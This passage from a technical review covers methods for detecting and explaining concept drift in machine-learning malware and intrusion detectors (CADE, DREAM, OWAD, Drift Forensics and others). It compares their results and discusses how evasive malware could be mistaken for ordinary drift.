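The first part is the reconstruction error, where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. It keeps the compressed numbers faithful to the input. The second part is the contrastive loss, which compares samples in pairs, with dᵢⱼ as the distance between samples i and j in the compressed space. If both belong to the same class, yᵢⱼ is 0 and the loss grows with their distance, so training pulls them together. If they belong to different classes, yᵢⱼ is 1 and training pushes them apart until their distance reaches m, after which the pair adds nothing to the contrastive loss. Yang and colleagues set m to 10 and λ, the weight on the contrastive part, to 0.1.

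After training, each known class should form a tight cluster. The system averages the compressed training samples of class i to find its centroid, and records how far each member lies from it. Let d̃ᵢ be the median of those distances. Some classes are naturally more scattered than others, so CADE measures the scatter with the median absolute deviation:

MADᵢ = 1.4826 × median of |d − d̃ᵢ| over the members of class i

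For each class i, CADE gives a new sample the score Aᵢ = |dᵢ − d̃ᵢ| / MADᵢ, where dᵢ is the sample's distance from the class centroid. The sample's overall score is the smallest Aᵢ over all classes. CADE labels the sample as drifting if its overall score exceeds 3.5, a conventional cut-off for outliers.

Suppose one family has a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, and another has a median of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.5. A sample 2.5 from the first centroid and 3.0 from the second scores 7.5 for the first family and 2.0 for the second. CADE does not flag it because, although it is an extreme outlier for the first family, it is typical of the second. CADE ranks the samples it flags by distance to the nearest centroid, so that analysts can start with the most unusual.

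### Explaining a distance instead of a decision

CADE also identifies the features that set a flagged sample apart from its nearest class. These features explain why the sample is unfamiliar, whatever the classifier decided, whereas the feature attributions described earlier explain the classifier's decision.

Yang and colleagues first tried the ordinary approach. They trained a classifier to imitate the drift detector's decision, then searched for the few features that, if changed, would move a flagged sample across the boundary into the familiar region. This almost never worked, which they attribute to two problems. There were too few drifting samples to learn the boundary well, even after they generated more by adding random noise. The space outside the known classes is also so large that a drifting sample usually lies far from any boundary. Changing a few features leaves it outside, so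 the search gets no signal about which changes helped.

Their alternative measures progress towards the centroid, which does not require a crossing.

1. The system picks a reference sample, the training sample closest to the centroid of the nearest class.
2. It rules out every feature on which the reference and the drifting sample already agree.
3. It replaces some of the remaining features of the drifting sample with the reference's values, compresses the result and measures the new distance to the centroid.
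4. It searches for a small set of replacements that shortens the distance most, with a penalty on the number of features. In place of a yes/no choice for each feature, it adjusts a probability of replacement, which lets it improve the set gradually by gradient descent.

Copying values from a real file avoids impossible values such as half a permission, but it also makes the explanation depend on the reference. If CADE placed the ambiguous three-feature file nearest to the SMS stealers, the reference would read SMS messages and load code but lack the payment library, so the explanation would be the library alone. If it placed the file nearest to the shopping apps, the explanation would be SMS access and run-time loading. An analyst might suspect tampering from the first explanation and a new kind of malware from the second, although the file is the same.

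### CADE's results

The main experiments simulate a new family by withholding one from training. For Android malware, Yang and colleagues used eight Drebin families with at least 100 samples each, 3,317 samples in all. They excluded Opfake, another large family, because antivirus engines disagreed about whether its members belonged to FakeInstaller. In each run they split seven families 80:20 by date into training and test sets, and put the eighth only in the test set. For network traffic they used four classes from IDS2018, a public dataset of recorded attacks: 66,245 benign flows, 11,732 from password guessing over SSH, 43,487 from a denial-of-service attack, and 9,238 from an infiltration. They withheld each attack in turn.

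The experiments compared CADE with Transcend and with an autoencoder that lacked the contrastive loss. The scores are based on an analyst inspecting samples in ranked order. Precision is the share of inspected samples that come from the withheld family, recall is the share of that family found, and effort is the number of samples inspected divided by the size of that family.

| Data | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Effort |
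|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Plain autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Drebin | Transcend | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Drebin | CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| IDS2018 | Plain autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| IDS2018 | Transcend | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| IDS2018 | CADE | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

CADE and the plain autoencoder have the same layers, so the gap between their results is the best evidence that the learned distance matters. The comparison with Transcend is less conclusive because Yang and colleagues built its nonconformity measure from the classifier's output probability, which they had already argued against using, and another measure might have done better. Transcend's results were also erratic rather than uniformly weak, with an F1 of 0.997 when the denial-of-service attack was withheld.

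For every method, the table reports the best F1 reached anywhere on the ranked list, but an analyst without the true labels would not know where to stop. CADE's ranking makes this less serious in some cases. When the withheld family was Iconosys, precision stayed above 0.97 through the first 150 samples, which covered almost the whole family. Transcend ranked mostly irrelevant samples at the top and reached a best F1 of 0.63.

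CADE did worst on FakeInstaller, where its precision fell to 82% by the time it had found every member of the family. The false alarms came largely from GingerMaster and Plankton, two families that had few samples in the training period and many variants later. These were cases of in-class evolution, but they counted as mistakes because only the withheld family was defined as drift.

Yang and colleagues also tested CADE on a larger scale with Windows malware, using 20,613 files from 395 families, collected between August 2019 and February 2020 and supplied by the security company Blue Hexagon. They trained on the largest 5, 10 or 15 families up to 10 January and tested on the following month, which contained at least 155 unseen families. CADE's F1 for detecting the unseen families was 0.97 with 5 known families, 0.95 with 10 and 0.87 with 15, compared with 0.76 for Transcend with 15. With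 15 known families, CADE detected samples from 140 of the 155 new families, but its recall over all their samples fell to 0.80. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to variants within known families that had moved further from their centroids than some of the new families had. A high drift score therefore does not reliably distinguish a new family from a changed known one.

In a brief test of in-class evolution, a detector trained on Drebin had an F1 of only 0.70 on Marvin. Labelling the 150 samples that CADE ranked highest and retraining raised this to 0.92, compared with 0.74 using Transcend's choices. Barbero and colleagues criticised this pair of datasets, so part of the improvement may come from learning how the Marvin collection differs from Drebin.

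To test the explanations, Yang and colleagues used FakeDoc and the infiltration attack as the withheld classes. They replaced the features each explanation listed with the reference's values, then measured the remaining distance to the centroid. On FakeDoc, the average distance fell from 5.363 to 0.065, and 97.64% of the altered samples crossed into the familiar region. The boundary method, allowed the same number of features, reduced the distance only to 3.960 and moved no samples across. On the infiltration traffic, replacing the features CADE listed shortened the distance by 80%, but only 1.41% of flows crossed. For nearly all flows, the listed features accounted for much of the anomaly, but replacing them was not enough to make the flow look familiar.

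The lists averaged 45 features for Android apps and 16 for flows. Yang and colleagues checked one FakeDoc sample by hand. Its nearest family was GingerMaster, and its 42 listed features included permissions and calls for reading, sending and receiving SMS messages. Published analyses describe FakeDoc as malware that signs victims up to premium SMS services, so the list matched the behavior that distinguishes the family.

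A Windows example is harder to interpret. Blue Hexagon's analysts had asked the team to include Tinba, a banking trojan known for evading machine-learning detectors. CADE listed 45 features that separated it from its nearest family, Wabot, including a compression tool that hides a program's contents, a Windows encryption library, and a setting that lets a program use more than two gigabytes of memory. Yang and colleagues suggest that the memory setting partly explains Tinba's success, because few malicious Windows files have it. They also note that 64-bit compilers switch it on by default. Tinba's developers may have chosen it to look legitimate, or they may never have thought about it. Compression is also ambiguous, since it makes files smaller as well as harder to read.

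### Behaviours that an analyst can correct

A list of 45 features is hard to interpret, and analysts who disagree with the list have no way to feed their objections back into CADE. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by explaining drift in terms of behaviours such as stealing private data, remote control or sending SMS messages.

DREAM keeps CADE's contrastive autoencoder but makes some of the compressed numbers each represent one malicious behaviour. Training penalises the network when one of these numbers does not match a behaviour label taken from threat reports. The other compressed numbers have no assigned behaviour, because different families share behaviours and the system still has to tell the families apart.

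A further loss ties the detector to the classifier it monitors. CADE never consults the classifier, so it can flag samples that the classifier handles well and pass others that it gets wrong. DREAM sends both the original sample x and its rebuilt version x̂ through the classifier M and compares the two sets of class probabilities:

L = −Σᵢ M(x)ᵢ log M(x̂)ᵢ

If the behaviours captured in the compressed numbers still describe the sample, the classifier should give the rebuilt version much the same answer as the original. The drift score adds the difference between the two answers to a measure of the classifier's uncertainty about the sample. Scoring a new sample does not require the training data, which is convenient for organisations that cannot store a malware collection on site.

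DREAM explains a flagged sample by swapping behaviours, whereas CADE swaps features. An analyst might then read that the sample belongs to a family called GhostCtrl and shows data theft, SMS activity, remote control and ransom demands. If one of these behaviours is wrong, the analyst corrects it along with the family label, and both the classifier and the drift detector learn from the correction.

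He and colleagues repeated the withheld-family design on Drebin and the newer Malradar collection, using eight families from each and three classifiers. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen drifting sample scores above a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over both datasets, DREAM's AUC was 11.5% higher than Transcendent's, 12.0% higher than CADE's and 13.6% higher than that of the classifier's raw probability. CADE did about as well as DREAM on the simple Drebin features, but its performance dropped by as much as 26.5% with classifiers that read sequences of program instructions or calls.

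The correction step helped most when labels were scarce. With ten labelled samples from the new family and the Drebin features, ordinary retraining gave an F1 of 0.173 and DREAM gave 0.805. With 100 labels, the scores were 0.923 and 0.975. On Malradar with the call-based classifier, the score at 40 labels rose only from 0.756 to 0.766. When 10% of the samples were mislabelled, ordinary retraining scored 0.822 and DREAM scored 0.945.

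No analysts took part in these tests. He et al. used existing reports to assign ten behaviours to whole families, then used those labels as the feedback. Real analysts would sometimes be unsure which behaviours a sample has, especially when the sample is new.

Their evaluation also casts doubt on CADE's explanations. They measured how much a replacement shortens the distance, and also the share of training samples whose drift score was at least as high as that of the altered sample. A larger share means the alteration made the sample look more normal to the detector. With feature lists, CADE shortened the distance by 97% and an adaptation of Integrated Gradients by 36%. On the second measure, however, CADE scored 0.173 and Integrated Gradients 0.228, with a wide spread in both. DREAM scored 0.331, and 0.391 when it explained by behaviours. CADE's method is designed to reduce distance, so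 its success on that measure is weak evidence that the listed features are the ones that matter to the classifier.

### When the hit is a wrong verdict

He and colleagues also ran a test with a different definition of drift. They trained a detector to separate 4,410 malicious from 43,641 benign Android apps dated 2015 to 2020, and counted a sample as drifting if the detector misclassified it.

| Method | Mean AUC, 2016–2020 |
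|---|---|
| CADE | 0.645 |
| Classifier's raw probability | 0.647 |
| Transcendent | 0.660 |
| HCC, a contrastive detector for binary classification | 0.667 |
| DREAM | 0.791 |

CADE was nearly perfect at finding withheld families, but it was no better at finding the classifier's errors than the raw probability, which its designers had dismissed. In 2020 CADE's AUC was 0.487, slightly worse than guessing. Transcendent beat the raw probability by about 0.01. Finding withheld families is a different task from finding errors, because a classifier often gets unfamiliar files right and can get familiar-looking ones wrong. A team that chose a drift detector by its score on withheld families could end up with one that finds few of the classifier's errors.

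Even DREAM's score of 0.791 means that about one pair in five is ranked in the wrong order. The score also doesn't distinguish between causes of error, because new benign apps, new malware and disguised malware all count as hits if the model misclassifies them.

### Shifts in normal activity

Many intrusion detectors are trained only on normal traffic or logs and raise an alarm when something differs from what they learned. In principle they can detect new attacks, but without labels they cannot distinguish a harmless change in normal activity from a real anomaly. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem and presents OWAD, a system that examines whole periods of data and tries to minimise the labelling it needs.

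OWAD first calibrates the detector's raw outputs, which are hard to compare because they tend to bunch together, with nearly every sample scoring between 0.9 and 1.0, for example. It replaces each output with the share of known normal samples that look less normal, so a calibrated value of 0.8 means that 80% of the reference samples scored lower. This is nearly the same quantity as Transcend's p-value, but OWAD uses it to compare periods, while Transcend uses it to decide whether to keep a single verdict.

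The system then sorts the calibrated values from the old and new periods into histograms and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. To judge whether the divergence is larger than chance would give, it runs a permutation test, which pools the samples, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split differs as much as the real one. In the team's trials, the test on raw outputs missed a shift known to be present, with p-values of 0.13 on network traffic and 0.06 on system logs. With calibrated outputs, both p-values rounded to zero.

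If the test finds a shift, OWAD looks for a set of samples that reproduces the new histogram using as many old samples and as few new ones as possible. Old samples already have labels, so reusing them saves work. An analyst inspects only the new samples in the set, which cover what the old data could not, and removes any real attacks. The old samples left out show what has stopped being normal. OWAD then updates the detector on the chosen samples, with a penalty that protects parameters that still encode valid old behaviour and leaves the others free to change.

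Han and colleagues evaluated OWAD on ten years of traffic to decoy machines at Kyoto University, 214 days of logs from a supercomputer, and 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OWAD's effect was clearest on the supercomputer logs. In the third period after training, the unmodified detector raised 6,585 false alarms and its F1 was 0.42. Adapting the detector once with OWAD in an earlier period, using labels for 30% of the new data, reduced the false alarms to 2,519 and raised F1 to 0.65. Transcendent, which the team had to alter to work with a detector that has no attack class, reached an F1 of 0.58 and missed 106 anomalies, compared with 35 for OWAD.

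The explanations from the public datasets point to changes whose causes nobody can now trace. In the Kyoto data, a particular intrusion alert first appeared in 2011, in about 15% of that year's records, and was gone by 2014. It might reflect a new attack, a new service or a revised rule set in the product that issues alerts, which would make it a pipeline change. UDP also rose from about 1% of flows until 2010 to more than 85% in 2014 and 2015. At Los Alamos, one user account could log in to 45 machines in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. Han and colleagues interpret patterns like this as normal behaviour by new users. But an intruder moving through a network would also connect to an unusual number of machines, and the model under test was meant to detect such movement.

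The team could trace causes in one case because they could question the people who ran the system. A large Chinese electricity company let them monitor logs from more than 20 control-system devices for 18 weeks, from October 2021 to February 2022, and the paper gives results for three devices. Between the first and last weeks, weekly false alarms rose from 45 to 1,678 on device B and from 68 to 3,103 on device C. Adapting both detectors in week 9 would have reduced the final week's false alarms to 154 on device B and 98 on device C. The cause on device B was a large change in the number of users and in the use of a file-transfer service. On device C, a system update changed the order in which services started. Operators had also started legitimate services and forgotten to close them.

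These are confirmed cases of innocent change, which makes them more useful for diagnosis than most results in this literature. However, the test had no confirmed attacks, so it shows how much noise OWAD removes but not whether it would also have removed an attack. That depends on the analyst who reviews the selected samples. If the analyst mistakes an intruder's activity for normal, the update trains the detector to ignore it. Han and colleagues leave wrong labels and deliberate attacks on OWAD to future work.

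### What a withheld family can show

The experiments differ in what they count as a success, and the definition determines which causes could have appeared in the results at all.

| Experiment | What counts as drift | Can new benign activity count? | Cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADE on Drebin, IDS2018 and Windows files | Family or attack withheld from training | No, every withheld class was malicious | No, only the family name |
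| DREAM with withheld families | Same | No | No |
| DREAM on misclassified apps | Wrong verdict | Yes | No |
| OWAD on public data | Change in the detector's outputs over time | Yes | No |
| OWAD at the electricity company | Same | Yes | Yes, for two devices |

In the rows with withheld families, every correct alarm is for a malicious sample by design, and the Drebin and Windows experiments contained no benign files. These results therefore don't show that a high CADE score indicates an attack. CADE measures only distance from known classes, so a sufficiently novel banking app should score just as high, though the experiments didn't test one.

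The data very likely included manipulated samples, but they were not labeled as manipulated. Blue Hexagon's analysts chose Tinba and Smokeloader for the Windows test because those families had evaded learned detectors, yet the experiment recorded their samples only as members of unseen families. The results therefore would not show whether CADE scored evasive new families differently from ordinary ones.

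The high share of new samples also inflates the scores. When Iconosys was the withheld family, its 152 samples made up about a fifth of the test set. A detector with precision and recall of 0.96 on this mix raises a false alarm on about 1% of familiar samples. If only one incoming sample in a hundred were new, about half of the same detector's alarms would be false. Those false alarms would include the variants of known families that caused problems for CADE on FakeInstaller, and an analyst would have to separate them from the new families before considering intent.

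A low score doesn't rule out manipulation either. Yang and colleagues leave to future work the case where an attacker alters a drifting sample until it looks familiar, and later experiments have tried CADE on manipulated samples. If the attacker succeeds, the file lies close to a known class, so the system neither flags nor explains it, and it never reaches the analyst's list.

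## Retrospective studies of why real detectors lost accuracy

In a retrospective study, researchers train a detector on the earliest files from an archive covering several years, watch its accuracy fall on the later ones, and then look for the reason. In an experiment that withholds a family from training, by contrast, they choose the drift in advance. Because antivirus companies have had years to examine the archived files, retrospective studies can use labels that nobody had when the files were new. The files are real, but most of the detectors are reconstructions that no one deployed.

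### Drift Forensics: finding the months and the families

Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, studied why a standard Android malware detector's performance declined between 2014 and 2018. They used the apps on which Barbero and colleagues had tested Transcendent. The detector was a linear classifier with Drebin's yes/no features, so each feature's attribution is its weight times its value.

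Their base model learned from the first six months only. For each later month, the team split the apps in half and tested every model on one half. An "oracle" model learned from the original six months plus the other half of the month, so it had already seen apps like those in the test. If the oracle does much better than the base model, the month contains something that the features can express and that the base model never learned. The gap in month t is

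d(t) = F1(oracle, t) − F1(base, t)

The team then picked the three months in which d(t) had grown most since the month before. For example, if the oracle led by 0.05 in one month and by 0.30 in the next, the second month would score 0.25. The three months were 25, 31 and 52, counted from the end of the training period, which fall roughly in mid-2016, early 2017 and late 2018. The rule favours sudden change, so it might miss a family that drifted a little every month.

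To find the families responsible, the team counted how many more apps of each family the oracle caught than the base model did, and divided by the number of apps in the month. Only Airpush stood out in month 25, while both Airpush and Dnotua did in months 31 and 52.

Another oracle learned from the month's malware but not from its benign apps. If changes in benign software had hurt the detector, the full oracle should have beaten this one, but it barely did. Chow and colleagues conclude that benign apps contributed little to the decay, which fits the low false-alarm rates that Haque and colleagues found over a longer period. The explanations of benign apps may still have changed, because a benign app can have a very unusual explanation and still receive the right verdict, as the banking app in the three-feature example did.

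### A new family and a changed family

Dnotua did not occur in the first six months and became common from month 31. The base model had therefore not been trained on it, which makes it a case of new-class drift. The team tested this diagnosis by adding Dnotua samples from months 31 to 36 to the original training data. Performance over the whole period improved markedly, although some drops remained.

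The attributions show which features the base model had underweighted. For the Dnotua apps that only the oracle caught, the mean weight of the web address googletagmanager.com was 0.7 in the base model and 41.7 in the oracle. The weight of startService, a call that starts a background task, rose from 0.6 to 34.0. Neither feature is malicious. The address belongs to a Google tool for tracking and advertising, and occurs in 89% of Dnotua apps but also in well over a third of benign ones. An analyst who saw only these attributions would learn which features had become useful for detection, but not what Dnotua does to a phone.

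The Airpush family was in the training data from the start, but the base model missed many later samples. The feature that gained the most weight was market.android.com, whose mean weight rose from 1.0 to 86.4. It appears in about half of Airpush apps and in fewer than 1% of benign ones. Only one of the five strongest features for Airpush in month 1 was still among the top five in month 31. For Revmob, a family the detector kept catching, the top two features were the same in months 1, 25 and 31.

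The team also trained a separate classifier on the early samples of each family and tested it on later ones. For Dnotua, "early" had to mean its first months in the data. The classifiers caught 100% of later samples for Revmob, 99% for Dnotua, 84% for Dowgin, 51% for Airpush and 37% for Kuguo. Chow and colleagues take the low figures as signs of evolution within the family. That seems right for Airpush, because its features changed as well. The Kuguo figure is harder to interpret because the classifier trained on early samples of Dowgin, a very similar family, caught 94% of later Kuguo apps, so later Kuguo still looked like existing adware. Kuguo may have become more like Dowgin, or its early samples may have been too few or too uniform to learn from.

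### What the oracle method leaves open

Chow and colleagues found 177 families in the data and kept the five largest. The detector decayed in a similar way on the reduced data, so that data probably contains the main causes, but it would leave out a small family that caused a brief, sharp loss. Four of the five are adware and the fifth, Dnotua, is what vendors call riskware, so the findings may not carry over to banking trojans or ransomware.

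The label "malicious" depends partly on policy in these families. Airpush is an advertising library, and many antivirus engines flag apps that contain older versions of it because those versions place ads among the phone's notifications, against Google's guidelines. A change in the library's code could come from an ordinary software update as easily as from an attempt to avoid detection.

The method also needs the true family of each sample in each month. Chow and colleagues accept this for retrospective investigation but admit that such labels are scarce in live use. They also warn that any bias in how the archive was built will appear as drift. If the archive happened to collect far more Dnotua apps from early 2017, the oracle would show the same gap as if the family had spread among real users.

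The oracle gap also responds the same way to disguise and novelty. Suppose SMS stealers with added payment libraries began arriving in month 31. An oracle trained on half of them would learn that a payment library no longer indicates that an app with SMS access is safe. It would catch more of the family than the base model would, and the payment library would top the list of changed features. Repackaged banking apps would give the same result. The method can identify a family and a feature, but an investigator would still have to work out why the feature was there.

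### Failures that began in the training data

A detector can also lose accuracy because someone retrained it badly. Fan, Shibahara and colleagues, in *Understanding Update of Machine-Learning-Based Malware Detection by Clustering Changes in Feature Attributions* (2021), studied this with 72,884 Android apps from 2016 to 2018, about 15% of them malicious. They retrained a random forest on a sliding one-year window, three times in all, and compared the SHAP values of the same app under the old and new models. For a feature with SHAP value v₁ before and v₂ after, they defined a rate of change:

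I = (v₂ − v₁ ± 0.01) / (min(|v₁|, |v₂|) + 0.01)

The sign in the numerator follows the direction of the change. The rate is large only when one value is sizeable and the other is near zero, so it picks out features that the model has recently started or stopped using. A clustering algorithm then groups apps that share at least half of their strongly changed features, and the operator examines the groups whose verdicts changed.

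The team made some updates fail on purpose by restricting the new training data. One version used malware from only three large families out of more than 40. Another used only malware that more than 20 antivirus products recognised. Either restriction could arise from a careless collection rule, with no attacker involved.

| Second update | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on later apps |
|---|---|---|
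| Old model, no update | 0.972 | 0.893 |
| Unrestricted data | 0.952 | 0.927 |
| Three families only | 0.969 | 0.898 |
| Easily detected malware only | 0.973 | 0.873 |

The worst model scored best on the standard check, cross-validation on the training data. Cross-validation only tests whether a model can recognise samples like those it was trained on, which is easy when the training set is narrow. The changes in attribution were more informative. After the three-family update, the model began misclassifying one group of malicious apps that it had previously classified correctly, and the group's SHAP values for components named com.qihoo.util and blue.sky.vn fell to zero. The new data had too few examples of these features, so the model stopped using them. After the update with easily detected malware, no group's verdicts changed, which meant the model had learned nothing from it.

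The signs were not perfectly reliable. Fan and colleagues treat a small number of groups as a sign that a model has learned too few families, but the second unrestricted update produced only one group and still worked well. No operators tried the method, and the team left a user study to later work.

These failures have an ordinary cause, but evasion could make the attributions stagnate in the same way. If attackers tuned their malware to evade the public scanners that supply a defender's labels, the defender would also end up training on easily detected malware.

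### A misplaced boundary or a changed concept

Drift alarms normally watch a detector's error rate, and an error rate can rise for different reasons. The detector's decision boundary may have been wrong from the start because the training data were thin. Or malware itself may have changed. Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin, in *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines* (2025), tried to separate these two cases with alarms at three levels:

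1. The main alarm watches the error rate of the whole detector.
2. A class alarm watches the error rate for malware alone, and another does so for benign files.
3. A concept alarm watches a second classifier for each class, which learns what the main detector knows about that class. For malware, it trains on the samples that the main detector got right, as "known malware", and on those it got wrong, as "unknown malware". If many new samples stop matching the known kind, the class has changed, whichever side of the boundary the samples fall on.

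An additional test estimates whether a changing class is moving towards the decision boundary, where the main detector's confidence is low. If the detector's average confidence is lower on the new cluster of samples than on the old one, say 60% against 80%, the class is approaching the boundary and will probably cause errors soon. The system can then retrain before they occur.

The three alarms can combine in eight ways, and Tripathi and colleagues assign a meaning to each.

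| Main alarm | Class alarm | Concept alarm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Normal operation |
| No | No | Yes | The class is changing but causes no errors yet; retrain early if it is moving towards the boundary |
| No | Yes | No | The boundary is misplaced, and the larger class hides the errors |
| No | Yes | Yes | As above, and the class is also changing |
| Yes | No | No | False alarm, from a chance run of errors |
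| Yes | No | Yes | False alarm, while the class changes in a harmless direction |
| Yes | Yes | No | The boundary is misplaced and overall accuracy suffers |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The class has changed and is causing errors now |

Accuracy on the Drebin apps fell from above 90% to below 80% whether the model was trained on the first three, five or seven periods. The experiment used only permissions as features and equal numbers of benign and malicious apps. The drop came from the malware class. Judging by the alarms, the early errors came from boundary problems and the later ones from real changes in the malware. The team attributed the early errors to its balancing step, which had discarded most of the benign apps and left the model with little training data.

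To test that explanation, they ran the system with two benign apps for every malicious one. As expected, it reported fewer boundary problems. It also raised more false alarms, but making the underlying drift detector less sensitive reduced these without producing more boundary problems. The same trends held across more than 5,000 runs and on the larger AndroZoo collection.

Tripathi and colleagues also report that their system explained every alarm on both datasets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the table has an entry for every possible combination. The tests with different class balances are better evidence, since they could have had the opposite result. But nobody independently knew which alarms came from a poor boundary and which from a changed class.

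Retraining when the concept alarm sounded gave the best F1 at every class balance tested. In the paper's timing runs on Drebin, however, the concept alarm triggered 13 retrainings where the ordinary alarm triggered 5, and the run took almost nine times as long. On AndroZoo the counts were 19 and 5. These runs do not support the abstract's claim of fewer retraining points.

The alarms also depend on correct labels arriving immediately. If an analyst needs two weeks to label a file, the explanation comes two weeks late, and a label that later flips from benign to malicious can set off an alarm without any real change. The system has only one concept per class, so it cannot identify which family changed.

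The paper calls drift "an attacker-induced phenomenon", yet no row of the table mentions an attacker. If disguised SMS stealers began to arrive in large numbers, the detector would classify them as benign, and the main alarm and the malware alarm would sound once the labels arrived. The concept alarm would probably sound too, since known malware rarely carries a payment library. Repackaged banking apps would set off the same three alarms, so both groups would end up in the last row.

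### Evolved malware that came from an evasion tool

Rules that a person can read offer another way to describe how a family changes. Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, used RIPPER, an algorithm that learns if–then rules from examples. A rule might assign a file to a family if one feature equals 72 and another lies between 10 and 48. They learned one set of rules from original samples of a family and another from "evolved" samples, and measured how far apart the sets were:

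d = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[xᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is 1 if the first set of rules flags sample i and 0 if not, yᵢ is the same for the second set, and n is the number of samples. The distance is the share of samples on which the two sets disagree. Comparing random halves of each original family gave the normal level of disagreement. The system reports drift when a distance exceeds the midpoint between the average distance within the original family and the average distance to the evolved samples.

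In 480 trials on six Windows families, the method was right 92.08% of the time. It made no mistakes on Agensla and Mokes but was wrong in 22.5% of trials on DCRat. For Mokes, the distance between two halves of the original family was up to fifteen times smaller than the distance to the evolved samples.

However, the researchers made the "evolved" samples themselves with MAB-Malware, a research tool that alters malicious files until a chosen classifier labels them benign, then removes the alterations that were not needed. They targeted a classifier built on EMBER, an older public dataset of Windows files, and kept only the altered files that evaded it. The method section describes this openly, but the title and abstract refer to family evolution, and a reader who stopped there would assume that criminals had made the changes.

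These files are a pure case of evasion by Sethi and Kantardzic's proposed criteria for adversarial drift, because only malicious files changed, the changes depended on a particular model, and every file kept in the study had fooled that model. The 92% therefore measures how well the rules register evasion by one tool. The study had no files from a family that had added a new function or moved to a new compiler, so it doesn't show how well the rules would register those changes. It also couldn't compare such changes with evasion, because its only other samples were unaltered.

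The choice of tool may also have made the task easier. A program that draws on one fixed list of changes could leave similar traces across a family, whereas real malware authors change things for many reasons and at different times. The rules that differ between the two sets would then reflect the tool's changes, and would mislead an analyst who read them as a history of the Mokes family.

The study gives some indirect evidence on manipulation. It shows that a method designed to detect drift will also report drift when files have been manipulated, and that its output doesn't distinguish the two. An operator who retrained on the basis of that report without investigating further would have mistaken an attack for routine ageing.

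### The same idea on files in time order

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, a follow-up from the same research group by Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, describes the earlier experiment as a simulation of drift, chosen because it fixed the moment drift began. The new study used real files from the six largest families in EMBER2024, in chronological order, so nobody knows when, or whether, a family drifted.

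The team trained small decision trees on each two-month window and turned them into rules. They measured a feature's importance by how often it appeared in the rules, giving more weight to conditions in short rules. They then used a rank correlation to check whether the change in importance from one window to the next went along with a fall in accuracy in the window after. A correlation of 1 means that larger changes always went with larger falls, and 0 means no relation.

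For trees that separated two malware families, the average correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.23 for Transcendent's rejection rate on the same test. Trees that separated a family from benign files showed no stable relation. One measure of rule change had a correlation of 0.8 for the wacatac family and −0.85 for cosmu. Two-week windows gave weaker results than two-month windows, which Kalný and colleagues interpret as a sign that families drift slowly. There were few windows to correlate, so the figures for single families can vary widely by chance.

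The results are much less clear-cut than the 92% in the generated data. The two studies measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the difference must come from the data. In the first study, every evolved file differed from the originals by design, whereas in the second, some families barely changed, and the trees for four of the six families stayed around 98% accurate against benign files.

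Kalný and colleagues had to make two assumptions about when drift had occurred. One was that drift shows up as a loss of accuracy, because adversaries modify malware to avoid detection. By this reasoning, every fall in accuracy is indirect evidence of evasion. The results of Chow and colleagues are evidence against this, since Dnotua reduced accuracy simply by being new to the model. Updating a model on a narrow training set, like those Fan and colleagues built, also reduces accuracy, even if the malware has not changed.

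### Longer records and other datasets

LAMDA, an Android benchmark by Haque and colleagues, is the longest record of changing attributions. It holds just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, in 1,380 malware families, plus more than 150,000 malicious samples that belong to no named family. Its month-to-month lists of important features changed almost completely, while those of an older dataset, API Graph, changed less. The best model's miss rate rose from 22% to 45% over several years on API Graph, and from 2% to 64% on LAMDA. Detection therefore worsened more on the dataset whose explanations changed more, but with only two datasets that could be a coincidence.

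Data can also change while a model's explanations stay the same. *FMMO* (2026) tested TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, on non-security data. Adding random noise to the inputs of two datasets slightly reduced accuracy but did not change the ranking of the most important features. In other trials, a separate drift test on the data detected changes that the feature rankings had missed.

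BenchMFC, a benchmark of Windows malware, has labels for the type of drift, which other researchers can check their methods against. According to *FARM* (2026), it contains more than 223,000 samples from 526 families collected between 2012 and 2022, and its creators marked some families as evolving (in-class evolution) and others as unseen (new-class drift).

An explanation of a drift score, such as CADE gives, is only as reliable as the score. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) tested another drift detector on withheld families. On eight Android families, the new detector's average F1 was 0.81 and CADE's was 0.62. CADE's designers had reported 0.96 for the same families, perhaps because they used the best value on a ranked list. On Windows malware, the new detector's F1 ranged from 0.99 for the berbew family to 0.51 for sfone. For a family like sfone,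 many of the explanations would concern samples that the detector had misjudged.

### Where manipulation went in these studies

Retrospective studies are good at finding ordinary causes because they can test them. Adding Dnotua to the training data repaired the accuracy loss, as expected if its absence had caused the loss. More data also improved a misplaced decision boundary, as expected if too little data had caused the error. None of the studies ran a comparable test for manipulation, and none reports it as a separate cause.

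| Study | Causes it could report | Place of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Changed benign apps, new family, changed family | None |
| Fan and colleagues | Narrow or uninformative training data | None |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Misplaced boundary, changed class, false alarm | Part of the general background to drift |
| Jurečková and Jureček | Change within a family | Every changed file was evasive, under the name of evolution |
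| Kalný and colleagues | Change within a family | Named as a type of evolution, but no file assigned to it |
| Haque and colleagues | Change over time in features, families and attributions | Listed among the causes of drift, not measured |

Kalný and colleagues come closest to separating drift from deliberate manipulation. They use an older distinction between natural evolution, where malware authors fix or extend their code; environmental evolution, where compilers and libraries change; and polymorphic evolution, where malware authors use packing, encryption or adversarial changes to avoid detectors. They call polymorphic evolution the most relevant to their work, but their experiments measure only how much the rules changed and don't sort the changes into the three types.

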